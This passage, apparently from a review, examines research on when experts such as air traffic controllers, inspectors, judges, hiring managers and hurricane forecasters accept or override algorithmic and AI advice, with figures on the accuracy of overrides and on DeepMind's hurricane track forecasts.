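That is a lot, but it isn't implausible if so few controllers repeat a solution in detail. Some of the replays were also averages of a controller's earlier solutions rather than exact copies. Inconsistency could therefore explain most or all of the rejections, so the 25% figure is poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

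The study of the nine trainees tested another explanation, that controllers had rejected advice because they couldn't see the reason for it. Half of the time, the trainees used a display that showed more clearly which aircraft was causing which conflict. They said they understood the advice better with this display, but accepted the same share of it with either display. They accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

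### Matching the controller's style

The MUFASA researchers had only recordings to test, not a real program. In a later European project, MAHALO, many of the same researchers built machine-learning models and varied both how closely the advice matched a controller's style and how much the display explained. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report that 34 controllers took part and analyse data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give the total as 36. These controllers were much more experienced than those in Ireland, averaging 21 years of experience in Italy and 17 in Sweden.

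Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts unaided. Four to six weeks later they supervised a program that managed routine traffic and advised them on conflicts. The advice came in three versions:

- Personal advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group advice followed the solutions of the controllers as a whole.
- Optimised advice ignored controllers' preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

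The display also had three levels of detail. The lowest showed controllers only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings that would lead to a conflict, and the highest added a written explanation, including the program's target distance between the two aircraft.

Controllers in both countries saw two conflicts repeatedly. Which advice they agreed with most depended on the conflict and the country:

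| Simulation | Distance the optimised advice aimed for | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised advice highest |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 nautical miles | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised above group |
| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group above optimised |

The Italian controllers preferred a machine that took no account of their style, which appears to contradict MUFASA. This may be because the personal advice wasn't closely tailored to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train a stable model of each one, so they constructed the advice from patterns in the earlier solutions, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned and in which direction. For conflict A, the controllers even rated the optimised advice as more like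 their own solutions than the personal advice was.

Whether the advice matched the distance a controller usually left between aircraft seems to have mattered more than the label "personal". Westin and colleagues divided the controllers into those who usually left about as much space as the optimised advice did and those who usually left more or less. The first half generally responded better to that advice. For conflict B in Italy, with the written explanation on screen, these controllers typically left the program's distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.6 nautical miles. With only seven or nine people in each half and dozens of comparisons, some of these differences are probably due to chance, and one went the other way.

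### When an explanation reveals a disagreement

More detailed displays did not increase acceptance overall, and acceptance tended to be lower with them. This is probably because they let controllers compare the program's target with their own preference. A controller who would have left 7 nautical miles and learns that the program is aiming for 10.5 has a reason to change the advice, but might not have noticed the difference from a line on the screen.

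This is what a reason check should do, so a fall in acceptance doesn't mean the explanation failed. Whether it leads to better decisions depends on whose distance is better. A larger gap gives more protection against the unexpected but lengthens the detour, and controllers can reasonably disagree about the balance.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need to be transparent as long as it does the right thing. Their experiment measured whether controllers liked the advice, not whether it was right, so it can't support such a broad claim. A controller who sees only a line is also less likely to notice when the program is wrong.

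Advice that copies the expert also copies the expert's errors. Westin warns that matching people's preferences can increase their trust in a system regardless of how well it performs. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that systems look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explain any departure from those preferences.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest another approach, in which a new system starts by copying the controller and gradually introduces better solutions as trust grows. None of these experiments tested it. The approach would also use trust the machine earned by agreeing with controllers to get them to accept different advice, so they would at least need to know about this and see evidence that the new solutions were better.

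Safety margins could cause the same kind of disagreement among design engineers. Suppose a program proposes an aircraft seat bracket that can carry 1.5 times the greatest expected load, and the engineer usually designs for twice the load. The engineer may accept the bracket if the program shows only its shape, but thicken it and lose the weight saving if the program also shows the margin. A program that copied the engineer's usual margin would avoid the disagreement but make every bracket as heavy as before. It would be better for the engineer to find out what margin the regulations require and test whether the bracket meets it.

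### Tracing faulty advice to its source

In the MUFASA experiments, the advice always resolved the conflict. In *Ecological interface design*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) tested whether a display could help people recognise advice that failed to do so. The 16 participants were aerospace engineering students and staff at Delft, not controllers, and had used the display before.

When a participant selected an aircraft, a circular diagram appeared around it. Triangles in the diagram marked the combinations of heading and speed that would bring the selected aircraft too close to another. The diagram used positions that the aircraft broadcast, while the main screen showed positions from radar.

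In half of the test scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true position. This moved its triangle and could leave a gap that looked safe but would lead to a conflict. As a result, three of the four pieces of advice in each of these scenarios were wrong. A careful participant could spot the fault by noticing that a triangle didn't line up with any aircraft on the radar screen.

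Eight participants had a feature that made this comparison easier. Clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft that had caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. The other eight had to match triangles to aircraft by eye.

In complex traffic, the group with the feature was better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong with its position. A difference this large would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. In simpler traffic, where people can more easily match triangles to aircraft by eye, the groups did not differ significantly.

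Better diagnosis did not clearly lead to better decisions about the advice. The group with the feature rejected more of the wrong advice, but the difference could be due to chance. Both groups often accepted wrong advice, and both accepted most of the correct advice, with no significant difference between them on the latter. The feature doesn't seem to have made people reject good advice, although with only eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

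The decisions are hard to interpret, partly because participants could steer an aircraft only after the program had given advice about it. Ten of the 16 used the advice mainly to gain control, clicking "accept" or "reject" to unlock the aircraft and then steering it as they wished. Altogether, participants gave 349 commands, when 256 would have been enough.

These participants therefore overrode some of the advice a few seconds after accepting it. Counting only the clicks would have overstated how much they relied on the program. The MAHALO researchers avoided this problem by recording how far controllers changed the advice before using it.

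Participants with the feature also inspected more aircraft than expected, and some grew frustrated when they noticed a better solution that the simulator didn't let them use. Borst and colleagues note that a display that helps people judge a piece of advice may also show them alternatives, which makes them more likely to disagree with the advice. Where several solutions are safe, disagreeing may take extra time without improving safety.

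### Inspectors who check an automated aid

In non-destructive testing, inspectors use methods such as X-rays, ultrasound or electric currents to search for flaws in a part without damaging it. Software can mark and measure possible flaws, but an inspector usually checks the results and signs the report.

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, gave 70 inspection trainees this task and analysed the results of 68. They received seven weld images containing 36 real flaws, along with reports that an automated aid had supposedly produced. Bertović had written the reports and planted seven errors in them: three missed flaws, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. The trainees could enlarge the images and measure every flaw themselves, so they could do an answer check.

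The trainees accepted 3.8 of the seven errors on average, and every trainee accepted at least one. Many had not done the checks the instructions required. Among the 44 trainees whose screens Bertović fully recorded, fewer than 40% measured all 36 flaws. Those who enlarged and measured fewer flaws also overlooked more of the aid's misses.

The same trainees often changed results that were correct. About 71% altered at least one correct size. They made the aid's results better in one way and worse in another:

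| | Aid alone | Aid checked by trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 91% | 94% |
| Flaws sized correctly | 94% | 86% |

The trainees therefore relied on the aid both too much and too little in the same task. The number of its errors a trainee accepted was almost unrelated to the number of its correct results they changed, so a trainee's general level of trust can't explain both kinds of mistake.

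The evidence of over-reliance is stronger. Bertović suspects that many of the altered sizes came from a misunderstanding, because trainees had to follow an unfamiliar rule about which pixels belonged to a flaw and enter a value in the right spreadsheet. Someone who misapplies the rule will change good measurements without distrusting the aid. No group worked without the aid, so the experiment doesn't show whether trainees would have found more or fewer flaws by themselves.

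### What inspectors knew about the aid

Bertović told half of the trainees that the aid's results were "almost always correct" and the other half that they were "not always correct". This made no detectable difference to how they later rated its performance. The result is not very surprising because the two descriptions are so similar, and neither included a figure the trainees could use.

A figure would have helped them decide what to do when they disagreed with the aid. Suppose the aid measures 94% of flaws correctly and an inspector 90%, and their errors are independent. In every 1,000 flaws there are then three kinds of case where at least one of them is wrong:

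| | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Aid right, inspector wrong | 0.94 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 94 |
| Inspector right, aid wrong | 0.90 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 54 |
| Both wrong | 0.10 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 6 |

When an inspector and the aid disagree, the aid is right a little over 60% of the time. The inspector shouldn't simply replace the aid's measurement with their own, but it is wrong often enough to justify measuring again.

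Experiencing the aid's errors may have affected trainees more than the description did. Trainees who discovered their first error early in the task accepted 2.9 of the seven errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who discovered one later. Seeing an error early may have led them to check more, which would be useful here, whereas people in the forecasting experiments responded to errors by abandoning a better model. But careful trainees would also tend to find their first error sooner, so early discovery may reflect their care rather than cause it.

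Trainees who described themselves as less willing to take risks accepted 2.4 of the aid's four wrong sizes and false alarms, compared with 1.7 for the others, possibly because contradicting the aid felt riskier than agreeing with it. In safety work, a manager who wants careful inspectors might therefore have to make clear that accepting a wrong result is also a risk.

The planted errors were unusually common and came early, and the trainees worked with simplified software. Qualified inspectors might do better. However, Bertović cites a study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced readers of mammograms also relied too much on a software aid. When the software missed a cancer or marked the wrong place, readers who used it found fewer of those cancers than readers who worked without it. Bertović also describes a study by Mosier and colleagues in which the more experienced professional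 pilots were less likely to notice what an automated system had missed.

People may check another person's work differently from a machine's. In a related experiment, Bertović had trainees check an earlier inspector's results and told some of them that the inspector was highly experienced. Bertović expected those trainees to make less effort, but they did better. The two experiments had different designs, so they can't establish whether inspectors check a machine's results less carefully than a colleague's.

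More recent work on inspection has concentrated on preparing people for AI tools. In a Munich seminar talk, *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, Bertovic (2025) identifies challenges of acceptance, trust, responsibility, loss of skills and the division of work between inspectors and AI. *Human-in-the-Loop* argues that AI should complement inspectors' intuition, and that inspectors need to learn to reason about probabilities and to question both their own judgements and the machine's. The trainees' results support the last point, since the trainees overlooked the aid's errors and added their own.

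### What people say and what they do

Questionnaire answers in these studies were a poor guide to behaviour. The experienced Swedish controllers rated advice labelled as human as safer, more efficient and closer to their own solutions than advice labelled as automated, and they slightly preferred to work with the human source in future. Those ratings alone might suggest algorithm aversion, but the controllers accepted nearly all of the advice under both labels, which might instead raise concern about over-reliance.

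Bertović's trainees rated their own performance and the aid's. Those who rated the aid higher did not accept more of its errors, and those who rated themselves higher did not change more of its correct results.

Specialists can also misjudge how people will behave with a machine. Before the experiment, Bertović had assessed the risks of several inspection methods. The method with an automated aid was rated less prone to human failure because the aid was believed to be highly reliable. But a reliable aid can lead inspectors to stop looking for what it has missed, which is a new kind of human failure.

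An engineering firm that surveys its staff about AI therefore learns what they think of it, which helps the firm plan training and hear objections. To find out how they will use AI, the firm would do better to give them real cases with known answers, including some that the machine gets wrong, and count the machine errors they accept and the correct results they change.

Even that would lack the pressure of real work, as did the experiments in which radiologists read old cases. A controller who accepts doubtful advice to get through a two-minute exercise might reject it when the planes carry passengers.

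## Records of overrides in working organisations

Many organisations log what a machine recommended, what the expert decided and what happened afterwards. These decisions have real consequences, and experts make them as part of their ordinary jobs. The experts may also know things that a researcher would leave out of a staged case. For example, a manager may have interviewed the applicant.

Override logs are hard to interpret mainly because they usually contain the outcome only for the option the expert chose. This gap can keep an inspector from learning how good a machine is, and it can mislead a researcher even with thousands of records. Suppose managers hire 100 people against a machine's advice and 70 of them do well. This is a poor result if 80 of the 100 applicants the machine preferred would have done well.

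### Hiring managers who overruled a test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green (the best rating), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Workers often left within about three months, after several weeks of paid training, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

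The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job. Some managers had more good applicants to choose from than others, so the researchers used a rate:

exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible

Suppose a manager has ten green and five yellow applicants, and hires two greens and one yellow. Eight green applicants are passed over, so hiring the yellow counts as eight exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 3 × 10 = 30 exceptions, the maximum for three hires, so the exception rate is 8 / 30, or 27%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

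Managers who overruled the hiring test more often hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) went with stays about 6% shorter. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers overruled the test only when they knew better.

Some applicants whom a manager had passed over got a job at the same place in a later month, which partly fills the gap in the log. Yellows and greens passed over for a red stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red did. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

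In the six firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, so there was no evidence that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity.

The researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. However, the result was similar when the researchers used only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also caution that managers' private information may be more useful in skilled jobs.

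### Judges who overruled a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how an algorithm would have done by itself, which comparing managers doesn't show. They used 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large American city. In deciding whether to release defendants before trial, the judges could by law consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence. The algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

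A judge may override the algorithm only because they want to detain more people overall. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

The judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and other judges had released nearly all defendants of this kind. If judges who release 80% of the low-scoring group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, extending that trend suggests a rate of 14% if the whole group were released. A judge who releases the same number of people but sees misconduct in 17% has done 3 percentage points worse than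 the algorithm would have.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. Their better results seem to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the other judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The other judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

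Ten per cent of 62 judges is only about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, therefore calls the evidence about their use of extra information suggestive.

Without random assignment of cases, Angelova and colleagues could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the same problem more generally. When experts know things that the data leave out, a log may give only a range for how a machine would compare with them. Researchers can get a single figure by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, those the expert acted on were no different from the rest. But this assumption is false if the expert has useful private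 information.

### Merchants who kept products the tool would have dropped

An organisation can avoid the problem by sometimes following the machine when an expert disagrees. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at a car parts retailer. A tool recommended which parts to remove from which stores, and merchants could overrule it. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants in the rest, so that it could compare profits from the same part under both decisions.

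The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. On average they did worse than the tool, as the Tapestry allocators did when they overruled a simple model. But the merchants did better than the tool on parts whose sales were still growing, and worse on parts with mature or declining sales. One plausible reason is that a new part has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits are reaching the age when that part wears out.

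Knowing this is more useful to the retailer than knowing that some merchants are better than others, because the retailer can tell in advance which parts are new. It could let merchants overrule the tool on those parts and have them follow it on the others.

### Packers who chose a bigger box

Workers may also override a machine because its instructions are hard to follow. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouse workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An algorithm designed to minimise empty space prescribed which box to use and how to arrange the items. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing on average.

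WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of departure from an algorithm's instructions. In some cases, workers know more than the algorithm and find a better solution, perhaps because they can see that a coat will fold smaller than its listed size. In others, they can't or don't want to follow the instructions exactly, for example when an order has many items.

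The researchers changed the algorithm rather than pressing workers to comply. They used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time with the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% with the old one, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Part of the delay therefore came from instructions that didn't allow for how people pack.

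### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong scores

Overrides are most valuable when the machine is faulty, but few organisations have records that show whether experts catch its faults. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has such records for its child-protection hotline, whose workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. The county marked the reports with the highest risk of a child's removal from home as "mandatory", so a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. It later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the scores.

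De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports. Workers investigated 66% of all the reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the program had marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. These are the figures for reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15:

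| Displayed score | Reports investigated | Investigated reports that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

When the displayed score was too high, workers mostly failed to correct for it, except at the top of the scale.

The workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. They could still look up the family's records, which contained the correct information, and relying on those records would have produced a similar pattern. But they didn't ignore the scores. Of the reports that a correctly working program would have marked as mandatory, they investigated 58% before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job without a score, and that people who start with one might be less able to manage when it is wrong.

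The county decided whether to offer services only after an investigation, so its records can't show how many children in danger the workers overlooked. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem by using hospital records, which include children whom nobody investigated. In a trial of 4,681 cases in another American county, they randomised whether teams of social workers could see a similar score for each report.

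When teams had access to the score, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of reports. They investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so they weren't following the score mechanically. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score prompted them to consider information it didn't include, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm alone would have. That estimate is less certain than the fall in admissions because, for legal and practical reasons, the algorithm never decided any group of cases alone.

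### Separating useful overrides from harmful ones

The merchants and the bail judges lost accuracy or profit by overriding the machine, but some of their overrides were worth keeping. An organisation can look for these by asking experts to record a reason for each override before anyone knows the outcome, and then checking whether the expert or the machine was right.

Suppose a firm's inspectors override a program's verdicts on 400 welds in a year. For each weld, they note whether they knew a relevant fact that the program didn't have, such as that the electrodes were damp, or read the same X-ray differently. The firm then checks all 400 welds with a more reliable test.

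| Reason for the override | Overrides | Inspector right | Program right | Net effect on correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew a fact the program lacked | 100 | 75 | 25 | +50 |
| Read the same X-ray differently | 300 | 105 | 195 | −90 |
| All overrides | 400 | 180 | 220 | −40 |

Banning overrides would have given the firm 40 more correct verdicts, while allowing only those based on a missing fact would have given it 90 more. The firm should count missed cracks and needless repairs separately, because their costs differ.

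A firm with too many overrides to test them all can test a random sample from each row. If no test exists, it can follow the machine in a random share of the disputed cases, as the car-parts retailer did, but only where a wrong decision wouldn't endanger anyone.

Sorting overrides by inspector is less reliable because each inspector makes so few. Twenty coin tosses give at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time, so 12 correct overrides out of 20 is weak evidence of skill. If the firm groups its overrides in enough ways, one group will look good by luck, so it should test any promising pattern on the next year's overrides before changing its rules.

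Overrides can affect disparities between groups as well as accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which Allegheny's workers reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated to 9%, compared with 20% under the algorithm alone. They also describe a Kentucky study in which judges overrode a recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. An organisation would need to compare overrides across groups to notice either effect.

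The recorded reasons also become less trustworthy once inspectors need them to justify an override. If inspectors know that they can override the program only when it lacks a relevant fact, some will claim to know such a fact whenever they disagree with it. The firm can ask them to name a fact that a colleague can confirm. If the same fact keeps proving useful, engineers can add it to the program's data. Overrides based on that fact may then do harm, because the program already accounts for it. The firm would therefore have to repeat the count after the change.

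## Hurricane forecasters and AI models scored against every storm

The US National Hurricane Center scores both its forecasters and their models on every storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, and publishes the results. It can do this because a hurricane follows the same path whichever forecast the experts choose, whereas a firm rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. This makes the Center the clearest case of domain experts who can check a machine quickly and publicly.

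They can check only the machine's record, because people have to evacuate before anyone knows whether a forecast was right. But the record grows fast, because every six hours the Center predicts where a storm's centre will be at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. Its 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 produced more than 1,100 predicted positions to compare with the real ones.

### How the Center keeps score

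The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines track error as the distance, in nautical miles (about 1.85 km each), between a storm's predicted position and its position on the "best track", the path the Center reconstructs afterwards.

Some storms are harder to predict than others, so a low average error may only mean an easy season. The Center therefore compares each error with that of a baseline model, which uses the storm's current motion and the past behaviour of storms but knows nothing about the surrounding atmosphere:

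skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In 2025, the Center's official Atlantic forecasts for 48 hours ahead were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average, and the baseline by 190.6. The skill was

100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6 = 72%

A perfect forecast would score 100%, and one no better than the baseline would score 0%.

When the Center ranks models against its own forecasters, it counts only the times when all of them made a forecast, so a model can't get a better score by having no forecast for a difficult storm. If a model finishes running after the forecasters' deadline, the Center takes the model's previous run, shifts it to match the storm's current position and scores the result, which is what forecasters could have used.

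The National Hurricane Center (2026) set up public web pages for these results in 2005 because people often asked how accurate its forecasts were. In 2025, its forecasters narrowly missed their target of an average error of 52 nautical miles for 48-hour Atlantic track forecasts.

### The first season with AI models

The Center first used AI-based models in real-time operations in 2025. The most accurate came from Google DeepMind. It learned patterns from past weather and nearly 5,000 past storms, whereas conventional weather models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. DeepMind's model produced up to 50 forecasts for each storm, and the Center scored their average.

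These are the average track errors in nautical miles that Cangialosi and colleagues report:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
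| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the errors of DeepMind's model were 4% to 18% lower than the official forecast's from 12 to 72 hours, though Cangialosi and colleagues call the difference slight. In the eastern Pacific, the model did best from 48 to 120 hours, with errors 6% to 27% lower. This comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because DeepMind's forecasts weren't available early in the season. As a result, the official figure for 48 hours in the Atlantic is lower here than in the skill calculation.

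The results for longer forecasts are less certain than they look. The five-day figures come from 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 Pacific ones, but forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The effective sample is therefore closer to a handful of storms in each ocean, and the Atlantic difference at five days could easily be due to chance.

In predicting wind strength, DeepMind's model was only about level with the official forecasts in the Atlantic and was worse at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, found that the official forecasts also caught more episodes of very rapid strengthening in Atlantic storms than any model available in real time. Copying DeepMind's model throughout would have improved most of the track forecasts but made the Pacific wind forecasts worse.

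### How the Center tested the models

According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the National Hurricane Center spent 2024 and 2025 learning about AI models, and tested them with its partners before using any for operational decisions. Forecasters began to consult them alongside conventional models during the 2025 season, as they gained experience.

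Using both kinds makes sense because, as Hogsett points out, they make different errors. A new model can therefore improve a combined forecast, as in the crack-depth example, even before anyone knows whether it is the best available.

The Center also had to test each AI model separately. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by the Miami television station's hurricane specialist, the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had lower track errors in 2025 than the official forecasts. But its wind forecasts were about as poor as the baseline's. It had learned from coarse reconstructions of past weather, in which hurricanes look weaker than they were. DeepMind had also trained its model on recorded hurricane strengths. A forecaster who trusted AI models in general because of their track forecasts would have underestimated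 some dangerous storms.

Forecasters used the new guidance for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. The winds steering the storm were weak, and the models disagreed widely about its path. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, the Center predicted that it would become a Category 4 hurricane. A day later, the Center predicted a track over western Jamaica that was only 11 nautical miles off.

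DeepMind's model gave forecasters extra confidence to issue such unusually aggressive forecasts, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin partly credit better conventional hurricane models. DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the forecasters' or slightly better, but the forecasters' wind forecasts had smaller errors than every model's up to four days ahead, so they weren't simply copying DeepMind's model. Hogsett warns against judging a model by one storm and notes that conventional models did better on others.

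### What forecasters want to know about a new tool

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters about experimental tools that predicted either hail or the type of thunderstorm. They worked in local offices rather than at the Hurricane Center, and the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the current AI hurricane models. Each forecaster read six pieces of information about one tool and sorted them by whether they raised, lowered or did not affect trust.

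Fourteen of the 16 forecasters trusted the tool more after seeing how its past predictions had turned out. The other two wanted more information to make sense of the statistics. In the laboratory, by contrast, people often used a better model less after seeing its errors. Forecasters may react differently because they know that every model makes errors, including the ones they already use.

Published results weren't enough for some forecasters. One said of opaque tools, "I do not believe it until I understand it and see it in action." Another described building a mental catalogue of which models do best in which kinds of weather. Such a catalogue can help a forecaster judge when to depart from a model, but the forecaster may remember the dramatic failures best. Other forecasters didn't care how a tool worked if it performed well. One wanted to know at first, but cared less after coming to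 trust the tool.

In *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) combined these interviews with 13 more about a tool for predicting coastal fog. They told 17 of the 29 forecasters at the start that the tool used AI, and the other 12 only at the end. None of the 12 thought worse of the tool after finding out, and some liked it more. None of the 29 opposed the use of AI in forecasting, although some worried that it would replace them.

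Wirz and colleagues caution that opponents of AI may have declined to take part or withheld their views from the interviewers. The interviews also recorded what forecasters said about unfamiliar prototypes, which may not predict whether forecasters would rely on them. The air traffic controllers' ratings, for example, poorly predicted which advice they accepted.

### A larger lead in 2026

DeepMind's model did even better against the official track forecasts in 2026. Its average error up to 6 September was as much as 30% lower at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). James Franklin, a former Center forecaster, compiled the figures, which cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on wind strength, and a method that combines several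 models and corrects their usual errors did better than both.

The Atlantic had an unusually quiet year. It had 10 named storms, and only one, Isaias, became a hurricane (NOAA, 2026, *Hurricane season wrap-up*). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). The scores for the whole season will therefore depend heavily on the Pacific, where DeepMind's model had its largest lead in 2025. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) calls the model's forecast for Isaias in October another big success. The Center published its full 2025 results the following March, so the 2026 results will probably appear in spring 2027.

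### Whether the remaining gap is aversion

If the forecasters' only aim were to minimise track error, these results would suggest they should have followed DeepMind's model more closely. They could hardly have known this in 2025. Norcross's *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* recalls that for most of that season nobody knew how much weight to give the model. The Center compared its forecasts with a dozen other models and methods in each ocean, and one of them was bound to look best afterwards, partly by luck.

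That excuse is weaker in 2026, when the forecasters had a full season's record. But the gap could have grown even if they gave the model more weight than before, because Google had updated it and it could now produce up to 1,000 forecasts for each storm.

These forecasters have relied on computer models for decades, so a general dislike of machines is an unlikely explanation, though they might still be wary of a new kind of model. They also had a practical problem in 2025, because forecasts from some AI models sometimes arrived too late for regular use.

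Besides accuracy, the Center aims to avoid forecasts that jump back and forth. An official who orders a city evacuated can't easily reverse the order six hours later. Forecasters therefore tend to adjust their forecasts gradually when a model's prediction changes, in case it changes back.

Suppose the Center and a machine both forecast that a storm will hit a certain port. The machine's next forecast puts landfall 60 miles east of there, and the forecaster moves the official forecast halfway towards the machine's at each update. The table gives each forecast in miles east of the port, first if the shift was a blip and the storm hits the port, then if the shift was real.

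| | Machine (blip) | Forecaster (blip) | Machine (real shift) | Forecaster (real shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Second update | 0 | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| Third update | 0 | 7.5 | 60 | 52.5 |
| **Average error** | **20** | **17.5** | **0** | **17.5** |

When a model's forecast shifts, a forecaster who moves the official forecast only halfway toward it gives the machine an advice weight of 0.5. This caution makes the official forecast steadier and slightly more accurate if the shift was a blip, but 17.5 miles less accurate on average if the shift was real. The forecaster can't tell which it is at the first update. The Center could count how often a model's past jumps lasted, and if they usually did, moving only halfway would be too cautious.

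The most accurate forecast of a storm can be less steady than its rivals. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest average track error, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official forecast track moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

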